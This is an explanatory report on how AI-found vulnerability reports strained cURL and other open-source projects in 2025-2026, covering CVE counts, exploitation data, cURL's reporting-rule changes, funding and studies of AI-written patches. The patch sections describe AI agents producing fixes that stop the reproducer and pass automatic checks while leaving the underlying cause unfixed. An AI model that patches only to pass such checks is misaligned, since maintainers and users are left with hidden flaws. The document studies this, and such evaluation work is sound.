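The faults may be much older than their CVE numbers. When Stenberg, posting as bagder, asked for a chart of the kernel's "explosion", Kroah-Hartman replied that the developers were "fixing lots of old debt" and not adding more buggy code. Version 5.15, released in 2021, introduced the most known vulnerabilities.

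CVEs also don't always represent separate flaws. jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) compares the CVEs published in 2025 with the 44,146 vulnerabilities that VulnDB, a commercial database, tracked in the same period, and concludes that at least 4,000 CVEs didn't represent distinct vulnerabilities. But VulnDB also holds more than 116,000 flaws that have no CVE.

cURL's dispute over a host name with a leading dot shows what one entry can amount to. Had MITRE ruled for the reporter in June, the 2026 total would have gone up by one for a bug that the maintainers had fixed the year before. Nobody would have been in any more danger.

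Stenberg writes in his slides that new findings tend to be less serious, but in Epoch AI's data the share of CVEs graded high or critical rose from 41 per cent in 2025 to 50 per cent in 2026. Some of the disagreement is because, for cURL, Epoch AI has to rely on outside CVSS scores, which can be far higher than the project's own grades. Scoring differences are unlikely to explain the rise across the whole catalogue, so cURL, which is heavily checked, is probably an exception.

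### What one CVE costs other people

One reason Stenberg gave for resisting the leading-dot CVE was that a needless CVE creates work for other people's security teams, which he wrote "does not land on us".

Nobody has measured how much time organisations spend finding out whether a CVE affects them, but the total could be large. If 10,000 organisations each spent 15 minutes on one CVE, that would take 2,500 hours, about a year's work at Stenberg's weekly hours, before anyone installed anything. For the leading-dot bug, they would have spent that time on a situation that practically never occurs.

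More CVEs don't mean more work for everyone, however. *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Curl* (2026), a single notice published on 14 October by CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, covers all 24 CVEs in that day's cURL release and lists every version before 8.23.0 as affected. Organisations that simply install each new version do the same work for 24 CVEs as for one, while those that assess each CVE separately or backport each fix to an old version have to repeat that work 24 times.

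Kroah-Hartman recommended the first approach for the kernel, noting that Android manages it for billions of devices. For those who can't, he suggested automatically discarding CVEs in files their system doesn't use, which normally leaves about 10 per cent of the CVEs. He wrote "Good luck with that!" to people who update only when a flaw makes the news.

### Whether attacks have increased

The number of flaws that attackers have used is a better measure of danger. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck keeps a longer one. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports 495 additions to that list in the first half of the year, 10 per cent more than in the previous six months.

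Other counts show faster growth. CISA added 245 flaws to its list in 2025 and was heading for 290 to 300 in 2026, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse*. Rapid7 (2026) reports a rise of up to 40 per cent in newly exploited flaws for the second quarter. Google's count grew fastest. Its threat researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, against 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article on the news site The Record.

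| Source | Period compared | Growth in exploited flaws | Growth in CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with the previous half | 10% | 45% |
| Trend Micro | 2026, as projected, with 2025 | 18 to 22% | 37% |
| Rapid7 | Second quarter of 2026 with a year earlier | Up to 40% | About 100%, high and critical only |
| Google | Monthly rate to August 2026 with 2025 | 67% | 79%, from Epoch AI's totals |

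In the first three rows, attacks grew roughly half as fast as CVEs or slower. In Google's row, they grew nearly as fast, and *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100 per cent. The difference may be partly because VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started using, while Google's 141 are all recent. Google's count also runs two months later, into the period when CVEs were rising fastest. VulnCheck, Trend Micro, Rapid7 and Google all sell security products.

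VulnCheck divides the number of exploited flaws by the number of new CVEs and gets 1.4 per cent, down from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023. Zero Day Clock is a public site that tracks both numbers but, by policy, does not calculate this percentage. More organisations can now issue CVEs, which increases the number of records but not the number of attacks, so the percentage can fall while the danger stays the same or grows.

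The evidence on speed is mixed too. VulnCheck found that the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29 to 23 per cent. About 200 CVEs came under attack within 31 days, close to VulnCheck's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

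All of VulnCheck's figures stop at the end of June. Two thirds of the CVEs from January to November came out after that, and attackers often take months to exploit a flaw, so a wave of attacks on the autumn's CVEs would not show up yet.

### Attackers with the same tools

Stenberg warned in May that attackers could find whatever flaws a project failed to find with AI. At least one such case is well supported. On 11 May Google reported that criminals had used AI to develop a working attack on a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source administration tool. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they planned to use it on a mass scale, but their own mistakes probably interfered, and the tool's developers have since fixed the flaw.

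Google was highly confident that AI had helped find the flaw and write the attack. Its evidence included the style of the code and an invented severity score. As with Stenberg's bug reports, these are weaker evidence that AI found the flaw than that it wrote the attack. The Decoder's *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack after AI was used* adds that state-backed groups in China and North Korea are using AI to search for vulnerabilities.

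Attackers can exploit flaws that others have found and published. An AI agent from the security company Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust, a commercial remote-access product. Greig reports that Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within a week. Google's researchers think AI may be making it easier for attackers to turn published fixes into attacks, and attribute the year's rise in exploitation mainly to flaws that were already public. If they are right, the more immediate risk for users of open-source software is installing a fix too late.

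So far, attackers have used few of the flaws that AI is known to have found. VulnCheck identified 1,061 such flaws and found evidence of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Those 14 include flaws in the Linux kernel and the publishing program Ghost, but none in cURL. VulnCheck concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to be exploited, though with only 14 cases the true rate could easily be somewhat higher or lower.

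These numbers are better evidence of flaws that defenders found with AI than of the danger Stenberg worried about, that attackers would find flaws first and keep quiet about them. An attack enters the lists only after somebody notices it. The Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged in its review of 2025 that its count might not reflect all exploitation of previously unknown flaws.

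## What happened when projects changed their reporting rules

Between May 2025 and October 2026, cURL asked reporters to declare their use of AI, banned people who sent slop, stopped paying for reports, moved from HackerOne to another platform and back, closed its inbox for a month, and moved minor vulnerabilities into public view. Only leaving HackerOne and closing the inbox clearly reduced the number of reports, and both reductions were brief.

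The rule changes were not controlled experiments. The AI tools kept improving throughout, and cURL ended its bounty and changed platform on the same day, 1 February 2026.

| Date | Change at cURL | What followed | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Reporters must say whether they used AI; instant bans for slop | Three or four reports admitted it; banned users could open new accounts | Other projects were getting slop too |
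| 1 February 2026 | No more rewards; reports go to GitHub | 8 reports in under a month | Heavy press coverage of the decision |
| 1 March 2026 | Reports go to HackerOne again, still without rewards | New reports at once, and soon much less slop | The Linux kernel's reports improved too |
| 1 July to 3 August 2026 | The team accepts no reports | 7 reports in the first week back | Summer holidays |
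| 26 October 2026 | LOW and MEDIUM reports go to the public tracker; stricter standard for LOW | More than 50 reports by 14 November | cURL joined Anthropic's OSS-Scanner |

### Declarations and bans

Stenberg told his FOSDEM audience that the question about AI use on the HackerOne form worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used it (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). People who answered honestly got a string of follow-up questions, and there was no penalty for answering falsely.

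Bans failed because a banned user could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped a little. It's FOSS's *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026) reports that the slop continued after Stenberg threatened the bans.

In July 2025 the team discussed on curl's mailing list whether to end the bounty to remove the incentive for "sloppers", but decided to wait. By 12 August Stenberg saw "a rather intense flood of rubbish". He suggested on the list (curl, 2025) moving from HackerOne to GitHub around September, hoping that it would be easier to control users there. He was still waiting to hear whether cURL could stay in the Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded programme that pays for reports about open-source software, if it moved.

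The bounty offered $500 for a LOW vulnerability and up to $10,000 for a CRITICAL one. Stenberg thought this explained why every report claimed to be critical. Even a 5 per cent chance of the smallest reward was worth an average of $25 per report, for a few minutes' work with a chatbot. The project lost far more than that in its maintainers' time.

### The end of the bounty and the month on GitHub

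The bounty had paid researchers over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). That averages at least about $1,150 per vulnerability, and Stenberg was happy with what the money had bought.

On 4 February 2026, Stenberg posted that, judging by early data, ending rewards for bug reports "may not make much difference". His weekly email of 12 February reported fewer submissions, but also slop in the new GitHub inbox, even though nobody could expect a reward there.

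The cURL team received eight reports while it was taking them through GitHub and confirmed one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 27 February 2026. Reports arrived at about a quarter of December's pace. The share confirmed was higher than in 2025, but eight reports are too few to show an improvement.

cURL left GitHub because its private reporting system lacked features the team needed. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) lists 15 problems. GitHub emailed the full text of each secret report to the team, with no way to switch this off. Maintainers couldn't label a report as slop, add a comment that the reporter couldn't see, or block a user directly from a report. They also couldn't publish rejected reports, which took away the public shaming that had worked to some degree on HackerOne.

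Stenberg also considered email, but that would have made it hard to see which cases were still open. When cURL returned to HackerOne, new reports came in immediately, as if they had been "just waiting for our Hackerone inbox to open up again".

In his weekly email of 13 March 2026, Stenberg wrote that slop "*may* have dropped", but he still thought it too early to draw conclusions. No reporter had asked about the missing reward. A week later he wrote that obvious slop was less frequent than before the bounty ended, and by 18 April he considered the period of large amounts of slop to be over.

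### Why the slop stopped

Stenberg's explanation is better tools. The other candidates are the loss of rewards and the change of platform.

The change of platform can't explain the better reports. cURL was using HackerOne both in January, when it received plenty of slop, and in March, when it received much less. Stenberg saw no change at HackerOne that could account for the difference. The platform does seem to explain most of February's drop in volume, because reports picked up as soon as cURL returned to HackerOne, even though it still wasn't paying for them.

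There is better evidence that the rewards mattered. Projects that still paid were getting many bad reports in the spring. ISC dismissed most of the reports from BIND's bounty programme. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its payments because of the number of "AI-generated illegitimate reports", according to heise online's *Due to AI*. People hoping for money had a reason to leave cURL in February, and the absence of complaints about rewards suggests that many did.

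But money can't be the whole explanation. Ending a bounty doesn't make anyone better at finding real faults. One member of Stenberg's FOSDEM audience said reports to their project had risen by 600 per cent, although it had never had a bounty. The Linux kernel's reports improved in late February without a comparable change of rules.

Better tools explain the accurate reports. As Stenberg noted in December 2025, these had begun to arrive while cURL was still paying.

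Better AI tools could also have reduced slop, even if the same people kept sending reports. Someone who pasted a chatbot's answer into a report in early 2025 might have described a bug in an invented function, and a year later could have sent cURL a real bug while taking no more care. cURL publishes its closed HackerOne reports, so a researcher could check whether the accounts that once sent slop now send accurate reports.

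Tools are therefore the best explanation for the overall improvement, but ending rewards probably helped cURL get rid of slop sooner than projects that kept paying. The two effects are hard to separate because cURL stopped paying only about a month before the reports improved.

The evidence from other projects that lost their bounties is also inconclusive. The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new submissions on 27 March, which ended the rewards for Node.js around the time a Node.js maintainer backed Stenberg on LinkedIn.

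### The July pause

On 15 June 2026 cURL announced that it would not accept or handle vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl summer of bliss* that the HackerOne form would close on 1 July and reopen at 9 a.m. on 3 August. The team would ignore reports sent by email, but ordinary bug reports and code changes could still go to GitHub. Customers with support contracts would get their usual service. cURL also postponed its next release by two weeks to allow time for any backlog.

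Stenberg expected people to ask about emergencies. He wrote, "Then we get to read about it in August," unless the person asking bought a support contract.

The break went better than the team had feared. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *What the bliss taught us* that within days the maintainers felt relieved and had time to review code changes that had been waiting. He ignored the one vulnerability report that reached his private address.

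Organisations that assign CVEs must respond within 72 hours to some critical vulnerabilities, and somebody reminded the cURL project of this rule before the break. Stenberg replied that in the worst case the organisation above cURL in the CVE system could assign a CVE number itself, which it never had to do.

The first report arrived half an hour after the form reopened. By the end of that week there were seven, including one confirmed vulnerability of LOW severity, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 8 August 2026. That was no more than in an ordinary week in April, though the team had feared far more.

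At the mid-April rate, about 40 reports would have arrived during the 33-day pause. Stenberg is also on the security teams of other projects that stayed open, and they saw no real slowdown, so a general summer lull doesn't easily explain the missing reports. Some people may have turned to other projects or not bothered to come back. If so, the pause reduced the maintainers' work, but any real faults those people had found were still in the code.

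The pause brought in no new support customers, and Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. But two weeks is a short time for a large company to approve a contract, and many companies don't know which of their products contain cURL.

The main objection was that the announcement helped attackers. In *Curl summer of bliss (curl will not process security vulnerabilities in July)*, on the Privacy Guides forum, Encounter5729 (2026) argued that attackers would know when new flaws would go unpatched, and that cURL had made this worse by planning a release for the week before the pause. The user wrote that "everyone needs vacations, but this feels like abandoning your post," and said the maintainers should have taken turns so that one was always on call.

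Others replied that people who depended on cURL needed the warning so that they could switch to another program or pay for support, though switching is harder when the library is inside a television or a car. A user called lyricism compared the announcement to telling the world that you will be away from home.

Commenters made similar arguments on the discussion site Hacker News, in secret-noun's thread *Curl will not accept vulnerability reports during July 2026* (2026). Several pointed out that criminals don't report what they find, and that someone with a working attack wouldn't wait for a particular month. When it was suggested that worried users could fix cURL themselves, one commenter answered that the hard part is getting a fix to everybody, since writing one is usually easy.

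The pause was most dangerous if an honest researcher and an attacker both found the same serious flaw in July, because the researcher's report would have waited for weeks while the attacker used the flaw. This was unlikely given cURL's record. The project received one report that it graded HIGH in the almost three years after October 2023, which implies about a 3 per cent chance of receiving one in any given month. The risk in July 2026 may have been higher because the tools had improved.

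Encounter5729's suggestion of a rota deserved more attention. Since the team can quickly tell that most submissions aren't severe, one person could probably have watched for emergencies and left everything else until August. But that person would still have had to read about 40 long reports, which is the work the maintainers needed a rest from.

When the pause ended, Stenberg knew of no major incident. He wrote that it was too early to be sure, but that he would be surprised to learn of one. Obenour (2026) had replied to the announcement on cURL's mailing list, calling the break well deserved and hoping that nobody would exploit a flaw during it. Several other projects also took time off, and Stenberg expects cURL to pause again.

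### Duplicates and the case against embargoes

The duplicate reports at cURL and the Linux kernel weaken the case for embargoes. If researchers keep finding the same flaw, attackers with the same tools can find it too.

In a simple model, other people find a flaw at random, after W days on average. The chance that at least one of them finds it during an embargo of T days is then 1 − e^(−T/W).

| Average time until someone else finds the flaw | Chance during an eight-week embargo | Chance during a one-week embargo |
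|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3% | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 14% | 2% |
| 60 days | 61% | 11% |
| 1 week | Over 99.9% | 63% |

When finding a flaw took rare skill and months of work, a project could reasonably assume the flaw was near the top of this table. If several people report a flaw within days, an eight-week embargo mostly keeps the information from users, though a much shorter one can still be useful.

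Tarreau and Torvalds consider secrecy pointless for flaws that AI tools find easily. Tarreau wrote on the oss-security mailing list that he instead removes unneeded details from the description of a code change, adds the fix and issues a release.

In an exchange that Ruano Rincón (2026) quotes on the same list, Yves-Alexis Perez of the Linux distribution Debian wrote that the vague descriptions in Tarreau's method also hide security fixes from the people who package the software for users. They can't study every change in every project, and without a warning they "definitely miss things here and there."

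Kroah-Hartman answered that a European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, would require projects to report their security fixes, so packagers could follow those reports. He expected this at the end of 2027. Ruano Rincón corrected him, saying that the reporting obligations, which fall on manufacturers, would begin on 11 September 2026.

cURL has long given packagers a private warning. Stenberg (2023), in *Pre-notification dilemmas*, explains that he began sending these notices to a mailing list for operating system makers in 2011, so that they could have updates ready when cURL announced a flaw. The list's rules allow at most ten days' notice, partly because a secret is harder to keep the longer it lasts and the more people know it.

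The best reply to Tarreau is that publishing a flaw helps more attackers than rediscovery does. When a project publishes a flaw with a reproducer, anyone can exploit it, including people who would never have searched the code, whereas each rediscovery adds only one person who knows about it. Attackers can keep exploiting the flaw until users update, which may take years for devices with built-in software.

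Some flaws are also more likely to be rediscovered than others. AISLE found faults in cURL that three other AI tools had missed, but it did not find the HIGH-severity flaw that Luna Tong reported three weeks later. Flaws that only one tool or one skilled person can find are still worth keeping secret for a while. Some are minor, but publishing a serious one early can do a project much more harm.

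### Minor vulnerabilities in public

cURL's policy since 26 October 2026 makes roughly this distinction, although it goes by severity and not by how hard a flaw is to find. Reports of HIGH and CRITICAL vulnerabilities stay private, while those rated LOW or MEDIUM go to the public issue tracker. A researcher who is unsure can still use HackerOne. If the team decides that the flaw is minor, it closes and publishes the report there and asks the researcher to submit it again on GitHub.

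Stenberg attributed the change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports, which had overloaded all the key maintainers. "We *must* act to survive," he wrote. He hoped the new policy would let more people share the work, though he didn't expect it to reduce the work each report required. Outsiders could help judge a report, check the fix and work out which versions the flaw affected.

He also hoped that public discussion would catch mistakes before a release. Researchers already use AI to examine each set of fixes once cURL announces it, and their findings become the next batch of reports. If they examine a fix while it is still in preparation, the team can deal with the related errors at the same time.

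According to Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments*, a maintainer puts the label "vuln:ASSESS" on any issue that might be a vulnerability, and anyone can comment. After a decision the label changes to LOW, MEDIUM or NONE, and the team will reconsider if someone makes a convincing case. The team also drafts the advisory in public, so packagers can follow a fix from the start. This avoids Perez's problem with quietly worded changes.

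However, attackers can read the same pages. Under the old procedure, they could see only an unexplained fix before the release. Now the report itself, often with a reproducer, can be public before a fix exists. cURL sends the full record to the CVE database only on release day, when the tools many companies rely on pick it up. An attacker who watches the tracker can therefore learn of a flaw weeks before most of the people who need to install the fix.

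Stenberg began entering the findings from Anthropic's first batch in the tracker on 5 November, and the next release was due on 9 December. The earliest entries would be public for up to 34 days before users could install an official version with the fixes. Stenberg conceded that the policy gives "bad people a slightly longer window of opportunity" to users' disadvantage, and said this was why he limited it to flaws that were "not terrible".

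The team also considered dismissing every LOW-severity report, but decided against it because another organisation could then assign the CVEs on appeal. It has instead gradually raised the standard for LOW. Stenberg wants to reject reports that depend on far-fetched combinations of options, as well as faults that occur every time, because any developer would notice those at once.

This reduces the number of advisories and CVEs, but somebody still has to read the report and explain the decision. In November Stenberg wrote that cURL's maintainers had "worked fiercely" to assess Anthropic's 45 findings, and ended with a list of ways readers could help. He gave no figures for how much outsiders had helped so far.

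### Limits at other projects and platforms

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for reports about many open-source projects since 2012, was the largest programme to close. It had awarded more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It allotted 80 per cent of the money to finding flaws and 20 per cent to fixing them. HackerOne, which runs the programme, explained that AI was changing the balance between the number of findings and projects' capacity to fix them.

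Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 11 April 2026 that cURL had been "just slightly ahead of them", and complained that very few security reporters ever contribute a fix.

The decision affected projects that hadn't asked for it. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project had been part of the programme since 2016 and had no other source of money for rewards. Node.js had also begun to require a minimum Signal, a HackerOne score based on the outcomes of a person's previous reports. Unlike an answer to a question about AI use, this score is hard to fake with a new account, but it can also exclude a newcomer who has found a real bug.

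Nextcloud still accepts reports but doesn't pay for them, and reporters must have checked the flaw by hand and be able to prove it with screenshots. It treats reports that show no effort as spam. Google stopped accepting AI reports in March, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), which cites InfoWorld. cURL couldn't ban them without turning away nearly everyone, since Stenberg sees signs of AI in every recent report.

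*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) lists the main new controls GitHub gave maintainers over code changes and public issues. By February a project could accept pull requests only from approved collaborators, or turn them off altogether. From 17 June it could cap how many pull requests each non-collaborator could have open at once, and from 29 June it could stop outsiders from opening issues. That last option would not suit cURL's new policy, because it would block outsiders' reports of minor vulnerabilities.

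By 20 November, a website that tracks projects' AI policies listed 221. Only 24 banned AI-generated contributions, while most of the others accepted them on conditions such as disclosure or human review. cURL's experience in 2025 suggests that a disclosure rule works poorly if people expect admitting AI use to count against them.

cURL has kept pull requests open to everyone. Nobody on the team needs to spend time on one until it has passed about 200 automated checks, Chiang notes. Security reports are harder to filter this way. A reproducer can show that a fault exists, but a person still has to decide whether it puts anyone at risk.

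Chiang thinks such limits hold back low-quality contributions, but warns against treating them as protection from attackers. The person behind the 2024 backdoor in the compression software xz, for example, published the malicious versions from an account that other developers already trusted.

### Why Stenberg won't ignore AI-found reports

Some opponents of AI have told Stenberg to ignore anything made with it. In *ignore the slop*, published four days before the October policy took effect, he answered that this "*cannot be done*" because the reports describe real problems. He doesn't call the current reports slop, because most of them are correct. He accepts that people can object to the technology, but refusing to fix a vulnerability because an AI found it would leave cURL's users exposed, and he would consider that close to a betrayal.

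He added that no law obliges the team to fix flaws in software it gives away. But cURL has a reputation for quality to protect and support contracts to honour.

Stenberg ignored reports for the whole of July, but reporters knew when they could come back, and the team assessed what they sent in August. A permanent refusal would leave reporters with nowhere to report a serious flaw privately, and some might publish or sell it instead.

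## Money, staff and AI-written fixes

Since cURL won't turn away AI-found reports, it needs either more people or less work per report. The big grants of 2026 mostly paid for help at other projects, and cURL still depends on its support customers. AI agents can usually write a patch that stops the reproducer from triggering the bug, but in two tests published in the autumn of 2026, even the best agents failed to write a patch that passed stricter checks for about 40 per cent of the flaws. AI has also brought cURL a record number of new contributors, whose code the maintainers have to review.

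### What companies pay cURL

In *The pressure*, Stenberg asked companies that use cURL commercially to buy support contracts, so that the project could pay more developers to share the work, but he wrote, "I totally expect us to ride out this storm by ourselves." He envied projects that had once shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them then got enough money to hire several full-time engineers. The July pause exempted paying customers but brought in no new ones.

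Much of the help cURL gets from companies is in wages and services. As of March 2026, according to curl's *Sponsors*, the encryption company wolfSSL employed Stenberg and let him work on cURL during paid hours. Fastly delivered the website, and GitHub and Teamviewer sponsored the systems that ran cURL's automated tests.

Cash donations are much smaller. cURL raised its first $100,000 in about 40 months, from April 2018 to July 2021. It came from 440 donors, with an average donation of about $77, according to *curl reaches 100K raised* (2021). Most of the money went on the bug bounty. In June 2026 Stenberg thanked two newer sponsors, the web company Automattic and the AI code-review company CodeRabbit, for giving $1,000 a month each.

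Together they give $24,000 a year. Assuming an experienced engineer costs $150,000 a year, that would pay for about eight weeks of work. cURL's *SPONSORS.md* tells potential donors that paying "an engineer or two" to work on the project might be even better than giving money.

Support contracts bring in more predictable money, though they also commit the team to maintaining older branches.

### Grants, engineers and coalitions

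On 17 March 2026, about two weeks before Stenberg's "tsunami" remark, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. The money came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the foundation's projects, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage it. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* describes the aim as helping maintainers fit AI security tools into their existing work, so not all of the money was meant for staff.

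Alpha-Omega pays for staff through a programme that started in May. It says in *SEIRs* that it funds 26 security engineers in 11 ecosystems, including Rust, Node.js, PHP, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. They check findings, help with fixes and step in when reports surge. The first engagements lasted six months, and Alpha-Omega has renewed the programme for another six.

cURL is not on the list. An organisation from the ecosystem has to contract each engineer, and cURL has no foundation behind it. Stenberg admits that this independence leaves the project "a little under-powered", but he values the freedom.

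Alpha-Omega projects that its engineers will validate, triage or fix about 7,300 findings in six months. That is about 11 per engineer per week, slightly more than the 8.4 reports a week that cURL was getting in April. But Alpha-Omega extrapolated the figure from two-week surveys and counted a quick dismissal the same as a finished fix. The engineers also look for flaws themselves, so the programme created some of this work.

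Drupal, which makes software for running websites, is a better example of how the money can help. According to Alpha-Omega, Drupal issued 256 security advisories in the five months from June 2026, more than in the previous two and a half years, and funded engineers helped its volunteer security team keep up. At the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which looks after two programming languages, the monthly number of CVEs rose from one in January to 80 in August. The foundation says the work needs sustained funding, which six-month terms don't guarantee.

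Companies and foundations have also formed coalitions to deal with the reports. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) counts at least five announced within about two months. He also reports that OpenSSL's security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70.

The largest, Lightwell, has a $5 billion budget, 400 times the March grants. But IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat set it up to protect Red Hat's business customers, so its budget is a poor indicator of what volunteer maintainers will get.

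To spare maintainers some of the sorting, Athena, led by the software security company Chainguard, removes duplicate findings and sends the rest in batches. By late June its two dozen member companies had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). SC Media does not report how many of those patches the projects had accepted. Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, told Poireault that banks had contacted the company because their AI models were finding vulnerabilities the banks were "not equipped to fix".

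The Linux Foundation's coalition, Akrites, offers a shared response team. It planned to start accepting AI-found reports in September (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). The US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, in July.

In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) report that a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects before maintainers saw any of them. That is an average of about 16 or 17 per project, about as many as cURL received every two weeks in April.

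### Why a patch can stop the reproducer and still be wrong

Maintainers would need less outside help if AI could fix the flaws it finds. Passing the obvious test, which is to run the reproducer again, is only weak evidence that a patch is correct.

The invented download program sends a password to the wrong site because it mishandles capital letters when it compares addresses. An AI agent could block the one redirect in the reproducer, but other addresses would still trigger the leak. It could also make the program stop sending passwords after any redirect, which would prevent the leak but break logins that used to work. To fix the leak without breaking those logins, a patch has to correct the comparison.

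The project's existing tests may not catch either mistake, because nobody wrote them with this fault in mind. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) adds that a security patch must also not introduce a new vulnerability or weaken something other code relies on.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. mruby translates a program into simpler instructions and then runs them. If a call has 15 or more arguments, the translator should pack them into an array. In one situation it miscounted and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part that runs the instructions then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it shouldn't have.

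mruby's developers corrected the count. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash to make sure the value really was an array. This stopped the reproducer, but similar calls elsewhere could still crash. And if the first argument happened to be an array, the program mistook its contents for the whole argument list and silently carried on with the wrong data.

### The AIxCC final of August 2025

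The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code based on real open-source projects, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The average task cost about $152.

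The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them, all in Java programs. CyberScoop reports that they patched none of the six real flaws in C, the language cURL is written in.

cURL was one of the targets. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Stenberg describes six planted flaws. Three involved invented protocols, one of them called "totallyfineprotocl", with code that wrote to an invalid address. Another copied part of a server's reply into a 64-byte space without checking that it would fit. Stenberg found the flaws "rather straight forward" and suspected that many tools could find them by October 2025. The organisers had considered putting old, genuine vulnerabilities back into the code, he learned, but didn't do so for cURL.

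A later analysis of the competition, *SoK* (2026), shows how often automatic checks let bad patches through. The researchers gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI agents, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 from one agent and 26 of the 57 from the other. Some patches put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop without correcting its cause, and one introduced a memory leak.

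The AI models for this experiment cost $341, and checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks, or about 44 minutes per patch at 40 hours a week.

### Tests of AI patches in 2026

In March 2026, *Why LLMs Fail* reported on 319 AI-written patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities. Just over half used a fundamentally wrong approach, but only 13 per cent failed to compile. Most of the bad patches therefore compiled, and a maintainer would have had to read them to reject them.

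Two studies from the autumn used newer models and compared the reproducer with stricter checks. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, took 112 old bugs from 84 projects and ran the tests each project's developers had added with their own fix. Shen and colleagues used 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, tried many variations of the crashing input, and checked that harmless inputs gave the same results as in a correctly repaired version.

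| Test | AI agent and model | Stops the reproducer | Passes the stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | OpenCode with Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Le and colleagues | OpenCode with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Le and colleagues | OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Shen and colleagues | OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |
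| Shen and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |

A patch can fail the stricter checks without being dangerous. In one of Le and colleagues' examples, PHP crashed when a program tried to create a range of values between a number and an empty list. One possible patch stops the crash by accepting only numbers or text used in the expected way. But it also rejects a range from 9.9 to the text "0", which PHP is supposed to accept, so some users' programs would stop working.

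Shen and colleagues also made their test hard on purpose by choosing only flaws whose cause lay away from the place where the program crashed, so 59 per cent is probably too low for flaws in general. But when they reviewed patches by hand, they found that about 7 per cent of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause unfixed.

The models are improving. Among patches that stopped the reproducer in Le and colleagues' test, the share that failed the developers' tests fell from 44 per cent with the oldest model to 33 per cent with the newest, and models released since may do better still. Spending more on each attempt helped less, with Codex's success rate rising by only about two percentage points when Shen and colleagues raised the limit from $5 to $25 per task.

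cURL's experience with the patches that OSS-Scanner suggested fits these results. Stenberg wrote that a few were almost exactly what was needed, but that more often somebody had to work through the long report and write the fix. He didn't count how many patches the team could use.

An imperfect patch can still save time by pointing to the right part of the code. But the maintainer has to understand the flaw's cause before accepting the patch, and if the flaw is subtle, that may be most of the work. The FreeBSD Foundation uses AI to look for vulnerabilities but has people write every patch.

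### New contributors and the reviews they need

In his email of 5 December 2026, Stenberg wrote that cURL would merge code from more authors in 2026 than in any previous year, and from far more first-time authors. He had noticed "a new wave of eager helpers" over the previous few months, and thought many of them were using AI to get "the help and confidence they need".

He called this great, but it meant he spent more of his own time reviewing, commenting on and merging their work. The team still reviews every contribution by hand. It also uses AI review tools, which often find another problem or two after the human reviewers have finished. Stenberg considers people much better than the tools at judging whether a change suits the project.

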